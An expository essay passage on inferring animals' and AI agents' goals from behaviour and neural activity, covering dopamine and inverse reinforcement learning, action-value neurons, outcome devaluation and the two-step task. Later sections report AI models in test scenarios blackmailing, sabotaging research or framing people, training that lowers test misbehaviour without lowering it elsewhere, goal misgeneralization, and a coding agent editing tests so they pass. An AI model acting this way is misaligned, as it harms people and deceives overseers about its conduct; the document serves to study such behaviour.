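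Behaviour can reveal how variable a reward is only if the animal cares about variability. In a simulated test, an agent that disliked risk could go to either of two goals, one of which had an unpredictable reward. It chose the reliable goal in nine runs out of ten, and the method correctly inferred that the other goal's reward was variable. But an agent that was indifferent to risk and liked the other goal less could make the same choices. The method avoids this ambiguity by assuming a particular attitude to risk, and nobody has measured the mice's attitude to risk.

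For the mice, the average fitted reward correlated with average dopamine at about 0.3, which is about 9 per cent of the variation. The correlation was lower for a version with fixed rewards and for Bayesian IRL. The method's inferred distributions were also closer in shape to the dopamine distributions than those from Bayesian IRL. The best version used a family of distributions that can be skewed. The fit determined the direction and degree of the skew, but Wu and colleagues chose the family because dopamine signals are known to be skewed.

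Both comparisons need a further baseline, the correlation between dopamine and the logarithm of how often each transition occurs. In Cao and colleagues' formula, any fitted reward includes the logarithm of the animal's choice probabilities, so it partly reflects which transitions are common. Markowitz and colleagues had already found that mice more often use syllables associated with more dopamine, so dopamine should correlate somewhat with fitted reward even if the reward model adds nothing. The baseline would show whether IRL recovered anything that counting transitions missed.

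### Neurons that drift

Researchers have also looked for value in individual neurons. In a typical experiment, an animal chooses repeatedly between two actions, and the chance that each one pays off changes from one block of trials to the next. After each trial, the modelled animal updates the value Q of the action it chose:

Q(t + 1) = Q(t) + α(R(t) − Q(t))

R is 1 if the action was rewarded and 0 if it was not, and α is the learning rate. If α is 0.1 and the value is 0.5, a reward raises the value to 0.55. The researchers estimate both values on every trial and look for neurons whose firing varies with only one of them. Several prominent studies reported that between 10 and 40 per cent of neurons in the striatum were such *action-value neurons*.

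Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, showed that neurons with no connection to the task can pass this test. They simulated neurons whose firing rate drifted at random, and compared their firing with values from a separate simulation of learning. The standard analysis labelled 42 per cent of these neurons as action-value neurons, when just under 10 per cent should have passed by chance. It gave the same label to the same share of simulated neurons that did encode an action value.

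A rough calculation shows how this happens. Suppose a neuron fires 2.5 times per trial on average, and a researcher compares the last 20 trials of two neighbouring blocks. Random variation between trials typically makes the two averages differ by about 0.5 spikes, so a standard test treats a difference of about 1 as significant. Now suppose the neuron's underlying rate also moves up or down at random by about 0.1 spikes per trial. Over the 43 or so trials from one block to the next, these movements typically add a difference of about 0.6. Combined, the two sources typically produce a difference of about 0.8, and roughly one comparison in five looks significant when only one in twenty should.

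The test produces false positives because it assumes that trials are independent. A drifting neuron fires at similar rates on neighbouring trials, and a value that changes gradually as the animal learns is also similar from one trial to the next, so the session contains far fewer independent observations than trials. Running more trials does not help, because a weaker relationship between firing rate and value then counts as significant, while the drift keeps accumulating. In the simulations, doubling the number of blocks did not reduce the false positives.

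Real neurons drift enough to cause the problem. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein took recordings from experiments unrelated to their simulated task and ran the standard analysis on them:

| Recording | Neurons wrongly labelled as action-value neurons |
|---|---|
| Motor cortex of an awake monkey (89 neurons) | 36 per cent |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats (39 neurons) | 23 per cent |
| Basal ganglia of rats in a different learning task | 43 per cent |

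Some earlier studies had tried to correct for drift in neurons' firing, for example by shuffling a neuron's spike counts within each block or by including its recent firing in the analysis. Even with these corrections, the analyses wrongly classified too many unrelated neurons as value neurons.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed comparing each neuron's activity with the values from its own session and from other sessions. A real action-value neuron should match the values from its own session unusually well, while a drifting neuron should match those from all sessions about equally. They applied this test to earlier recordings from the basal ganglia of rats. The standard analysis had classified 32 per cent of the neurons as action-value neurons, but the new test classified only 3.6 per cent, not far above the roughly 2 per cent expected by chance. Some of the neurons may still have encoded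 action values, because even with a looser threshold the test detected only 29 per cent of the simulated neurons that did.

### Value or choice?

Even a neuron that is truly related to the task may not encode value. An animal can learn to choose well by adjusting the probability of each action directly, as Coddington and colleagues' simulated agents did. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated such a learner, which had no action values, along with neurons that encoded only its probability of choosing action 1. The standard analysis still labelled 38 per cent of these neurons as action-value neurons.

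An analyst can still fit values to this learner's choices, and the learner's probability of choosing action 1 will follow the difference between the fitted values, Q₁ − Q₂. A neuron that encodes this probability is therefore correlated with both values. Because the neuron's firing is noisy, often only one correlation reaches significance, and the analyst wrongly concludes that the neuron encodes only that value.

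The sum of the two values can help distinguish between the explanations. If the chance of reward rises from 10 per cent to 90 per cent for both actions, the difference between their values stays at zero, so a neuron that encodes the value of one action should respond, but one that encodes the choice should not. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein therefore recommend varying the reward probabilities at random from trial to trial, with a colour to mark each combination, and counting a neuron as encoding action value only if its activity follows both the sum and the difference. In simulations, 32 per cent of action-value neurons passed this test, compared with 5 per cent of choice neurons and 0.2 per cent of drifting ones. They accept that no analysis can rule out every alternative, since a neuron might, for example, encode the ratio of the values.

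### The reply

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, reanalysed recordings from their earlier studies of 27 rats choosing between two arms of a maze for water. They used four tests that allow for drift. One was Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's comparison with other sessions, and another compared each neuron's firing with values from simulated rats doing the same task. The other two scrambled each neuron's firing record but preserved how strongly its firing on one trial resembled its firing on nearby trials.

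The researchers first tried all four tests on simulated neurons with no relation to value. Each gave the intended false-positive rate of about 5 per cent, compared with more than 10 per cent for the conventional test. On the real neurons, three of the tests found significantly more action-value neurons than chance in every region examined except the dorsolateral striatum. The fourth test, the comparison with other sessions, found fewer, but still more than chance in several regions. Shin and colleagues think this test was too strict for their data. The better arm changed sides at the start of every block, and blocks were similar in length, so the values in different sessions tended to move together or in opposite directions.

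A weakness of their check on false positives is that deviations in the simulated neurons' firing rates fade too quickly. They matched the simulated neurons to the real ones on how similar firing was from one trial to the next, but only about a tenth of any deviation remains after ten trials. The drift that matters lasts for tens of trials, about as long as a block, and Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's drifting neurons never return to a fixed level. The two scrambling methods partly make up for this because they start from each real neuron's own record, but they assume that its statistics stay the same throughout the session, which is false for a neuron that keeps drifting in one direction.

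Shin and colleagues also tested whether the neurons encoded only the coming choice. Depending on the region, between 26 and 63 per cent of the action-value neurons followed the sum of the two values, which a neuron encoding only the choice would not do. At most 23 per cent followed a single action value but not the sum or the difference. The researchers found similar mixtures in three monkeys whose options changed at random from trial to trial, so drift could not have produced the result.

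Many parts of the brain seem to carry signals related to value, but early counts of value neurons were probably too high. Few neurons encode only the value of one action. A neuron that follows the sum of the action values might also reflect how alert or motivated the animal is when rewards are plentiful.

### Switching neurons off

Recordings alone don't show whether a signal affects what the animal does. *NeuRL*, which decodes a fitted reward from rats' neurons, includes an experiment that addresses this question. The rats had to hold down a lever until they felt a vibration 1.6 seconds later, then release it within 0.6 seconds. The method can fit a reward that exactly reproduces any pattern of releases, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the reward is real.

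The method used the decoded reward to predict the 0.2-second step in which a rat would let go. It predicted the exact step on 36 per cent of new trials for one rat and 44 per cent for another, compared with 21 and 34 per cent for a network that predicted the action directly from the neurons. However, the decoder also received the time since the start of the trial, which almost fully determines the state in this task. A decoder with no access to the neurons could therefore learn the average reward for each step. Comparing the method's results with and without the neural data would show how much the neurons contributed.

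The researchers then simulated switching off a group of neurons and compared the predicted change in behaviour with the effect of inhibiting such neurons in four other rats. The predicted and actual changes were similar, which suggests that the neurons influence when a rat lets go. But these neurons are in a region that plans forelimb movements, so they may encode the plan to let go rather than the reward for doing so.

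### Reading goals from an AI model's activity

Developers can record every reward an AI agent receives in training, so they do not need a theory of dopamine to find its reward signal. But the signal normally stops when training ends, and any goal the agent has must then be stored in its network. Researchers who use probes to look for that goal can make both of the errors that led neuroscientists to mistake other neurons for value neurons.

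A probe may appear to read a coding agent's expected chance of success from the agent's internal activity when it only picks up how long the task has lasted. Over a long task, the agent's chance of success changes gradually, but so do the length of the text it has read and the topic it is working on. Steps from the same run are not independent observations, so researchers should test the probe on whole runs that they did not use to train it.

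They should also compare its accuracy with what drift alone can produce. Markowitz and colleagues did this with a model that used mice's past dopamine to predict how often they would use each syllable. Its predictions correlated with the real counts at 0.20. When the researchers shifted the whole dopamine record in time, which preserves its slow changes but breaks its link with the behaviour, the correlation fell to 0.04. For an AI agent, researchers can do the same, or pair its activity with success estimates from other runs. If all the runs get harder at the same points, the second comparison will be too strict, as it probably was for Shin and colleagues' rats. Researchers can also take one measurement from each of thousands of separate runs of the agent, with the conditions assigned at random, which is a cleaner design but rarely practical with animals.

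A probe meant to measure how much an agent values an option may instead detect how likely the agent is to choose it. Researchers can often calculate a language model's choice probabilities exactly, so they can check whether the probe's reading still varies when those probabilities stay the same. They can also improve both options together, such as by doubling the payment for each of two tasks. If the reading for each task rises but the choice probabilities don't change, the probe is detecting more than those probabilities. It might still be responding to something other than value, such as the larger numbers in the text.

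A probe that passes these tests still shows only a correlation. Arghal and colleagues could decode a map of the maze from their language model, but copying the activity of single layers never changed its moves. When researchers intervene, the size of the change matters. Markowitz and colleagues matched their flashes to natural dopamine rises and found no immediate effect on movement. Stimulating for several seconds released far more dopamine than normal, and the mice sped up. If they had used only the stronger stimulation, they might have concluded that everyday dopamine rises drive movement directly. Researchers who amplify a supposed goal inside an AI model risk the same mistake if they push its activity well outside its range in ordinary use.

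## Devalued food and a moved coin: changing the outcome to find the goal

Researchers can also test an agent's goal without looking inside it, by changing how much the agent values the supposed goal. A rat that presses a lever to get food should press less once it no longer wants the food, while a rat that presses only because the lever is there and pressing has produced food before should keep pressing. Psychologists call the first behaviour *goal-directed* and the second a *habit*. They tell them apart by *outcome devaluation*, which means making a reward worthless to the animal and testing whether it still performs the action that produced the reward.

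### Rats that went off their food

Adams and Dickinson published an experiment in 1981 that set the pattern for later ones. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes it. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The researchers then let some of the rats eat pellets and injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several pairings, these rats ate fewer pellets. The other rats got the same pellets and injections, but at separate times. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but no pellets came. The rats for which pellets had been paired with illness pressed less than the others.

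The rats became ill away from the lever, so illness never followed a press. Illness alone did not reduce pressing in the control group. Adams and Dickinson also gave the rats a second food that arrived whether or not they pressed. The rats pressed less when the earned food had made them ill than when the free food had, so they were not simply put off by the box where they had eaten bad food.

Experimenters give no food in the final test because even a habitual rat can learn from new results. Suppose a rat stores only a value for pressing, and each result moves that value a tenth of the way towards the value of what the rat has just received. The stored value is 1 after training, and a pellet is now worth −1. One press that delivered a pellet would lower the stored value to 0.8, and a second would lower it to 0.62, so this rat would soon press less too. Without pellets, the stored value falls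 at the same rate in both groups. Only a rat that connects pressing with pellets, and pellets with their current value, should press less than the controls from the start. Bouton (2021) explains in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that a habitual rat keeps pressing for a pellet it would refuse if offered.

A rat can pass this test without planning. *Predictive representations* (2024) raises the possibility that the rat could store a forecast of what usually follows each action and multiply it by the current value of each outcome. If pressing brings a pellet 90 per cent of the time, and the pellet's value drops from 1 to −1, the value of pressing drops from 0.9 to −0.9 without the rat imagining any sequence of events. To detect planning, researchers have to change where actions lead as well as the value of the outcomes.

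### Tasting the food again

A rat may keep pressing the lever because it hasn't yet discovered that it dislikes the food. In later experiments, Balleine and Dickinson paired sugar water with illness only once. The rats went on pressing for it unless they had tasted it again between the illness and the test. Balleine and Dickinson call this learning through tasting *incentive learning*. Rescorla, however, found that rats pressed less even if they hadn't tasted the food again.

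Balleine and colleagues think the difference depends on how close an action is to the reward. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. The rats worked for water at first, and then for sugar water in a single session. The researchers injected half the rats with lithium chloride straight after that session and the other half six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar.

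The next day, with no sugar available, the rats that had immediately fallen ill performed the second action less often than the others did, but performed the first just as often. When sugar was available again, they soon performed both actions less. In a second experiment, tasting the sugar before the test reduced the first action but did not affect the second.

A reward function that rewards only sugar cannot explain this, because devaluing the sugar should make both actions less attractive. An analyst who recorded only the first action would have concluded that the rats still wanted sugar, and one who recorded only the second would have concluded the opposite.

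### Does long training create habits?

In 1982, Adams reported that long training could make lever pressing insensitive to devaluation. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* reproduces data from a similar study, in which rats that had earned 120 rewards pressed less at the start of the test if their food had been devalued. Devaluation had little effect on rats that had earned 360. One explanation is that animals rely on whichever estimate of an action's value is more reliable. Stored values take many rewards to become accurate, so they guide behaviour only late in training.

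Practice alone is not enough to form a habit, however. Bouton reviews experiments in which rats could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was on. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less once they disliked the pellets. They had earned food during only about half of the tones. Rats that earned at least one pellet during every tone formed a habit after the same number of rewarded presses. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to an action once its reward becomes predictable. But when the cue was the lever sliding into the box, rats formed habits whether or not the reward was predictable. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, this took only a few sessions.

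Other results are just as mixed. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats working for alcohol were still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions, though some individuals had become less sensitive and others more. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* reports that long training made mice's lever pressing insensitive to devaluation, but not their licking or their checking for the reward. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit and colleagues describe five failed attempts to create habits in people through long training. These included attempts to repeat the one earlier experiment that had succeeded, in which people pressed keys for M&Ms or Fritos over one or three days.

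Even when long training has an effect, practice may not be the cause. Rats that train longer while hungry also eat more pellets while hungry, and this experience can keep them pressing once they are no longer hungry. They press less if they have first eaten enough pellets while well fed.

A rat that keeps responding may therefore have a habit, may not yet have learned that the food is bad, or may have forgotten which action earns which food. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, discuss a human example from Gillan and colleagues, who found that patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder responded more than healthy people did for outcomes they knew were now worthless. The patients also knew less about which response earned which outcome, so habit is not the only explanation.

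### Rewards that depend on the body

Letting an animal eat its fill also devalues food, and is less drastic than making it ill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice had 45 minutes before each test to drink either the flavour of liquid food they had been earning or a different one. Briefly trained mice pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had been earning. A fixed reward for that flavour cannot describe these mice, because the flavour's value to them changed within an hour.

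Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive rewards from the state of the body. Each bodily quantity i, such as water or sodium, has a current level Hᵢ and an ideal level Hᵢ*. The animal's *drive* D measures how far the body is from the ideal. *Heterogeneous appetite patterns in depression*, which applies the model to human appetite, gives the formulas:

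D(H) = (Σᵢ |Hᵢ* − Hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

K is what the animal takes in, and the reward r is the resulting reduction in drive. The numbers n and m set how steeply the drive grows. If n is 4, m is 2 and only water is short, the drive is the square of the shortage, so a mouse that is 4 units short has a drive of 16. A drink of one unit lowers the drive to 9, which gives a reward of 7. The next three drinks give rewards of 5, 3 and 1. A fifth would take the mouse past its ideal level and give a reward of −1.

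Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking these rewards amounts to keeping the body stable. Potential shaping gives a simple way to see the connection. If H′ is the body's next state, the reward is D(H) − D(H′). Adding a shaping term with the drive itself as the potential leaves:

D(H) − D(H′) + βD(H′) − D(H) = −(1 − β)D(H′)

With a discount factor β of 0.9, this is a penalty of a tenth of the remaining drive at every step. So in a task that continues indefinitely, a mouse rewarded for relieving its thirst makes the same choices as one punished for staying thirsty, and we cannot tell from those choices which description is right.

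### A sudden taste for salt

Salt is a stricter test of these models because animals find it very unpleasant when they have enough sodium and attractive when they lack it. According to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, laboratory animals almost never run short of sodium, so researchers can give them an appetite they have never had.

In a 2013 experiment by Robinson and Berridge, rats learned that an intensely salty liquid followed the appearance of a certain lever, and they kept away from the lever. The researchers then depleted the rats' sodium for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached it at once, before they had tasted the salt in their new state. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* makes the same point, that salt appetite guides behaviour before animals have had a chance to relearn what salt is worth.

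This result counts against models in which an animal stores one value for a cue and changes it only through new experience. Suppose the salty liquid adds 3 units of sodium. By the formula above, it is worth −9 to a rat with the ideal amount and 15 to a rat that is 4 units short. A rat that had stored a value near −9 for the lever would still have avoided the lever after losing sodium. A model that calculates rewards from bodily needs makes the same wrong prediction if the animal stores only the results. Letting bodily need amplify the stored value does not help either, because multiplying −9 by a positive number leaves it negative.

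The rats must have kept some information about what the lever predicted and combined it with their present need. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces this idea to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who proposed in the 1980s that bodily state changes the appeal of a cue much as it changes the appeal of food. The contrast with the rats that had to taste sugar again suggests that animals value outcomes in more than one way. The body's needs seem to directly affect whether an animal approaches a food cue, while actions further from the food may depend on what the animal remembers of eating it.

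An analyst who fitted rewards to the rats' behaviour before the depletion would have given salt a negative reward and predicted that they would keep avoiding the lever. More data of the same kind would not have corrected this prediction, because it would also have come from rats that had never lacked sodium.

### Moving the coin

Besides their experiment with cheese in a maze, Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent often missed it and went to the end of the level. They concluded that the agent had learned to pursue the end of the level.

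The percentage of coins collected is weak evidence that the agent wanted them, because a moved coin often lies in its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way still got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The difference could have come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues made a better comparison, between how often the agent got the coin and how often it would have run into an invisible one. By this measure, seeing the coin made some difference even to an agent that had always found it at the end of the level during training.

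The more often Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random during training, the less often the agent ignored it later. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, reports that training with coins anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in later tests. *CoinRun* describes an agent that learned to go for moved coins by continuing to train on the new levels without any information about rewards.

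Moving the coin worked because new environments can separate reward functions that fit equally well in the old one, as Amin and Singh proved. But it did not test whether the agent was goal-directed in the sense tested in rats. An agent that wants to reach the end of the level and one with a habit of running right would both run past the coin. Levels that end on the left would distinguish them. The maze agent gives better evidence of a goal, since it had to find its way to the corner in mazes with different layouts.

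Researchers could not have devalued the coin for this agent as Adams and Dickinson devalued pellets for rats. The agent saw only the screen, and its network no longer changed after training. Setting the coin's reward to zero would therefore not have changed its moves, so by the standard used for rats, all of its behaviour was habit.

### Training on the test

The coin agents were tiny by today's standards, but developers of language models face a similar question when they train a model on cases that resemble a test. A higher score on the test may mean that the model's goals have changed, or only that it has learned how to behave in such cases.

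*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this in older versions of Anthropic's Claude. The tests put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar cases in which the AI did not misbehave. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the training answers also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

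However, training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. They found the same pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on similar cases. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training.

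Training on conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked better. Matching its effect on the test score took 28 times as much test-like data, and the resulting model also did best in an older version of the audit. Variety in training helped, as it did with the coin, but moving a coin along a level varies only one thing. The dilemmas in the test-like data also varied in their details, but they always put the AI itself in a similar position.

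In one test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Changing the name does not change what the AI could gain from the sabotage, so the possible gain cannot fully explain the misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the scenario as the beginning of a dramatic story and reverted to what it had learned about how AIs behave in fiction.

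Models can learn different values even from identical training examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different sets of intended values, then gave them all the same alignment training. The models adopted different values in new situations.

### Devaluation for a language model

A language-model agent has no hunger to satisfy, but people can tell it that an outcome no longer matters. Schulz and Scheuber propose an experiment based on the one with rats. Two identical copies of an agent would learn to earn rewards by giving particular responses to cues, but one would train for much longer than the other. The researchers would then make an outcome worthless, either by telling the agents or by setting the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase without telling them. As with the rats, they would test both copies without feedback.

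A third copy would get no such training and would only be given a description of the other copies' training. The text that language models learn from includes a great deal about habits, so they might produce the expected pattern without having formed a habit. If the third copy behaved like the trained ones, the experiment would not show that training had created a habit. Schulz and Scheuber would also try to find and switch off any pathway in the network that links a cue directly to a response. If a habit had been overriding the agent's goal, the agent should then become sensitive to devaluation again. Schulz and Scheuber have proposed this experiment but not yet run it.

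The silent version is closer to the original experiment, but the agent needs some way to learn that the reward is gone. Telling the agent is easier, but it may take the statement as an instruction and stop out of obedience, whatever it had been pursuing. Similarly, De Wit and colleagues suggested that instructions about what an outcome is worth might prompt people to think deliberately, which could hide a habit.

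The free food in Adams and Dickinson's experiment suggests a way to control for this. Suppose a coding agent has been editing tests so that they pass. Researchers could give some copies a note in the project's files saying that test results no longer count towards the score, and give other copies a note saying that the program's speed no longer counts. If only the first note reduced the editing, the agent had probably been editing the tests to raise its score. If neither did, the researchers would still need to check that the agent had read and believed the note, just as a rat has to find out that the food has become unpleasant.

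The nearest existing experiments change what an agent is told to value. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues tried the opposite of devaluation and report that prompts meant to motivate models had only a moderate effect on how fully the models used their abilities. The models' effort may depend little on what they are told is at stake, or the encouragement may have been unconvincing.

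*Technical Report* (2025) tested whether agents drift from their assigned goals while managing a simulated portfolio of shares. The possible goals included maximising profit and minimising emissions, and in some runs the goal switched. At the end, the researchers asked the agents what their goal was. When the switch was the only pressure on them, agents that no longer stated the assigned goal almost always described a mixture of the assigned and competing goals. Only GPT-4o mini ever named the competing goal alone. A mixed answer might mean that the other goal still influenced the agent, or that the agent was summarising every instruction it could still read. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by copying the agent, deleting the competing instruction from the records of some copies before the final trades, and comparing what those copies bought with what the others bought.

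## The two-step choice task: good fits to the wrong strategy

Devaluing an outcome usually gives researchers a single test of each animal. Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a choice task for people that repeats a similar test throughout a session (*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011). The players' goal is known, because they are playing for money. The task is meant to show whether they pursue it by planning ahead or by repeating choices that were rewarded.

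### Rare transitions as the mark of planning

On each trial, the player first chooses between two options, A and B. Option A leads to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and a blue screen 30 per cent, and B does the reverse. Each screen offers two further options, each with its own chance of paying out. These chances drift slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

A *model-free* learner stores how much reward has followed each first choice and ignores which screen the choice led to. A *model-based* learner, or planner, tracks how good the pink and blue screens are and works out which first choice is likely to lead to the better one.

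Suppose a player chooses A, lands on blue through a rare transition, and wins. Each learner starts with all its values at 0.5, counts a win as 1, and moves the value it updates halfway towards the result. The model-free learner raises A to 0.75 and leaves B at 0.5, so it favours A on the next trial. The planner raises blue to 0.75. That makes A worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 and B worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675, so the planner favours switching to B.

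The two learners disagree only after rare transitions:

| Transition and result | Model-free learner tends to | Planner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Usual, win | repeat its first choice | repeat |
| Usual, no win | switch | switch |
| Rare, win | repeat | switch |
| Rare, no win | switch | repeat |

Daw and colleagues tested 17 people for 201 trials each and found signs of both strategies. Winning made people more likely to repeat their first choice overall, an effect that was positive in 14 of the 17. The effect of winning also depended on the type of transition, as it would for a planner, in 10 of them. The researchers then fitted a hybrid model, which gives each first choice the value:

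Q = w Q_planner + (1 − w) Q_model-free

The median weight on planning, w, was 0.39. The hybrid fitted the choices better than either strategy alone.

Brain scans seemed to confirm this. Activity in the ventral striatum, which researchers had linked to model-free prediction errors, also reflected the planner's values, more strongly in people with a higher w. But the main analysis tested only for signals calculated from the same two strategies, so it could not have revealed a third.

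### Simpler learners that look like planners

*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports that planning brings no extra reward in the original task. In simulations by Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, a planner was rewarded on 55.7 per cent of trials, a model-free learner on 55.8 per cent, and random choices on 50 per cent. People plan anyway, but animals often use an easier strategy, such as always choosing the same option. Researchers who adapt the task for animals therefore change it so that good choices earn more reward.

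Akam and colleagues studied such a version, in which the usual transition happens 80 per cent of the time and each second stage has only one option. One second stage pays off on 80 per cent of visits and the other on 20 per cent, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. Planning now helps, as a planner wins on 64.9 per cent of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4 per cent.

However, the model-free learner now also showed the planner's pattern of staying and switching, although it took no account of transitions. To see why, suppose pink is the better screen, so A is the right choice. A player who chooses A gets both a rare transition and a win on only 4 per cent of trials, because the rare transition leads to blue, which seldom gives a win. For a player who chooses B, the figure is 16 per cent. If players chose A and B equally often, 80 per cent of the wins after rare transitions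 would follow the wrong choice. A model-free learner's wrong choices mostly occur when its values for the two options are close, or when it happens to pick the one it values less. In either case, it is fairly likely to switch on the next trial, whatever the transition was.

Adding a term to the analysis for whether the first choice was correct removed the false sign of planning. The real planner still showed the effect, but it was about a third smaller. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, likewise found that small changes in the task's design can make purely model-free learners produce the pattern associated with planning.

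Akam and colleagues found a second problem that the correction does not solve. A learner could follow a fixed rule: choose A after a win on pink or no win on blue, and choose B after a win on blue or no win on pink. This rule is only a habit, but it reproduces the planner's column in the table exactly. It also earned more reward than ordinary model-free learning, so a well-trained animal would have reason to learn it. An analyst can detect the rule because it depends only on the last trial, while a planner's choices depend on several.

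A more sophisticated shortcut is to estimate which screen is currently better and use a stored response for each case. If the learner starts with no idea which screen is better, one win on blue raises the probability that it is blue to 80 per cent. A second win raises it to about 94 per cent, allowing for a 2 per cent chance that the screens have swapped in between. The learner then chooses B because that is its stored response to "blue is better", without working out where B leads. Akam and colleagues call this a *latent-state* strategy. It earned about as much reward as planning and drew on several past trials. Model fitting could still distinguish it from planning in simulated sessions of 10,000 trials, but the differences were small, and real data sets are usually much smaller.

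The planner and the latent-state learner behave differently if the links between choices and screens change. Once the planner learns that A now usually leads to blue, it can choose A to get there. The latent-state learner keeps choosing B until it has learned new responses.

### What rats and mice do

Miller, Botvinick and Brody adapted the task for rats in 2017. In the version that *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* describes, a rat chooses one of two ports, which usually makes a particular outcome port available and sometimes the other. The outcome port then gives water with a probability of 80 or 20 per cent, and these probabilities reverse at unpredictable times. The rats appeared to plan. According to *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry*, silencing either the dorsal hippocampus or the orbitofrontal cortex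 reduced the planning component of the fitted model.

That is good evidence that these regions contribute to whatever strategy the rats used, but it doesn't show that the strategy was planning. The links between choices and outcome ports stayed the same for each rat, so a rat could have used a latent-state strategy, which the same regions might also support. The review suggests that rats show less model-free learning than people because they get more training. Long training would also give them time to learn the shortcuts that Akam and colleagues describe.

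*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* presents a better task, in which the links also reverse occasionally. A rule such as "after a win on blue, choose B" then works only until the next reversal, while a planner just has to learn the new links.

Intervening on the brain can also help identify an animal's strategy when its choices alone leave it unclear. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) gave mice a two-step task and switched dopamine neurons on or off when the result arrived. If dopamine directly strengthened the last choice, switching the neurons on or off should have changed what the mice did next, as it changed how often Markowitz and colleagues' mice repeated a movement. It had no effect on the mice's later choices, although real rewards strongly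 influenced them. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues conclude that the mice used rewards as evidence about a hidden state of the task, which makes the latent-state strategy a serious candidate for real animals.

### Planners that look like a mixture

The opposite mistake is to see model-free learning in someone who plans from a wrong idea of the task. Springer Nature Communities' *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* recounts how Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare came across this by accident. In their study of habits, winning affected players' choices in ways that neither strategy could explain, and they concluded that the players had misunderstood the task.

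In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) replaced the abstract instructions with stories that gave a reason for the rare transitions. Players travelled by magic carpet in one story and by spaceship in the other. They report that people given these more detailed instructions relied mainly on planning, with little if any simple model-free influence.

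*Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018), an early presentation of the work, compares the fitted weights on planning. The median weight was 0.76 in the magic carpet version and 0.79 in the spaceship version, compared with 0.39 in the original study and 0.27 in a replication with 206 people. The transition and payout probabilities were the same as in the original, so a change in the benefits of planning cannot explain the difference. The samples were small, though, with 24 people in one version and 21 in the other.

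Feher da Silva and Hare also simulated learners that always planned but misunderstood the task. Some assumed that one first-stage symbol was unlucky and halved the value of whatever followed it. Others learned quickly after usual transitions, with a learning rate of 0.8, and slowly after rare ones, with a rate of 0.2. The standard analyses classified both kinds of learner as combining planning with model-free learning.

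In the second case, the learner starts with both screens at 0.5 and chooses A. If it wins on pink, pink rises to 0.9, which puts A ahead of B by 0.16. If it wins on blue, blue rises only to 0.6, and A falls behind by 0.04. Averaged over the two kinds of transition, winning gives A an advantage of 0.06. An ordinary planner would learn equally fast on both screens, so the two effects would cancel out. In the analysis, the remaining advantage counts as model-free learning, although this learner plans throughout.

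People who were told the spaceship story still repeated winning choices slightly more than a perfect planner would. The first stage of this version used different pictures with the same meaning. If winning had strengthened the response to a particular picture, this extra repetition should have been weaker when the next trial showed a different picture, but it was about the same. Feher da Silva and Hare therefore attribute the extra repetition to people misunderstanding the task.

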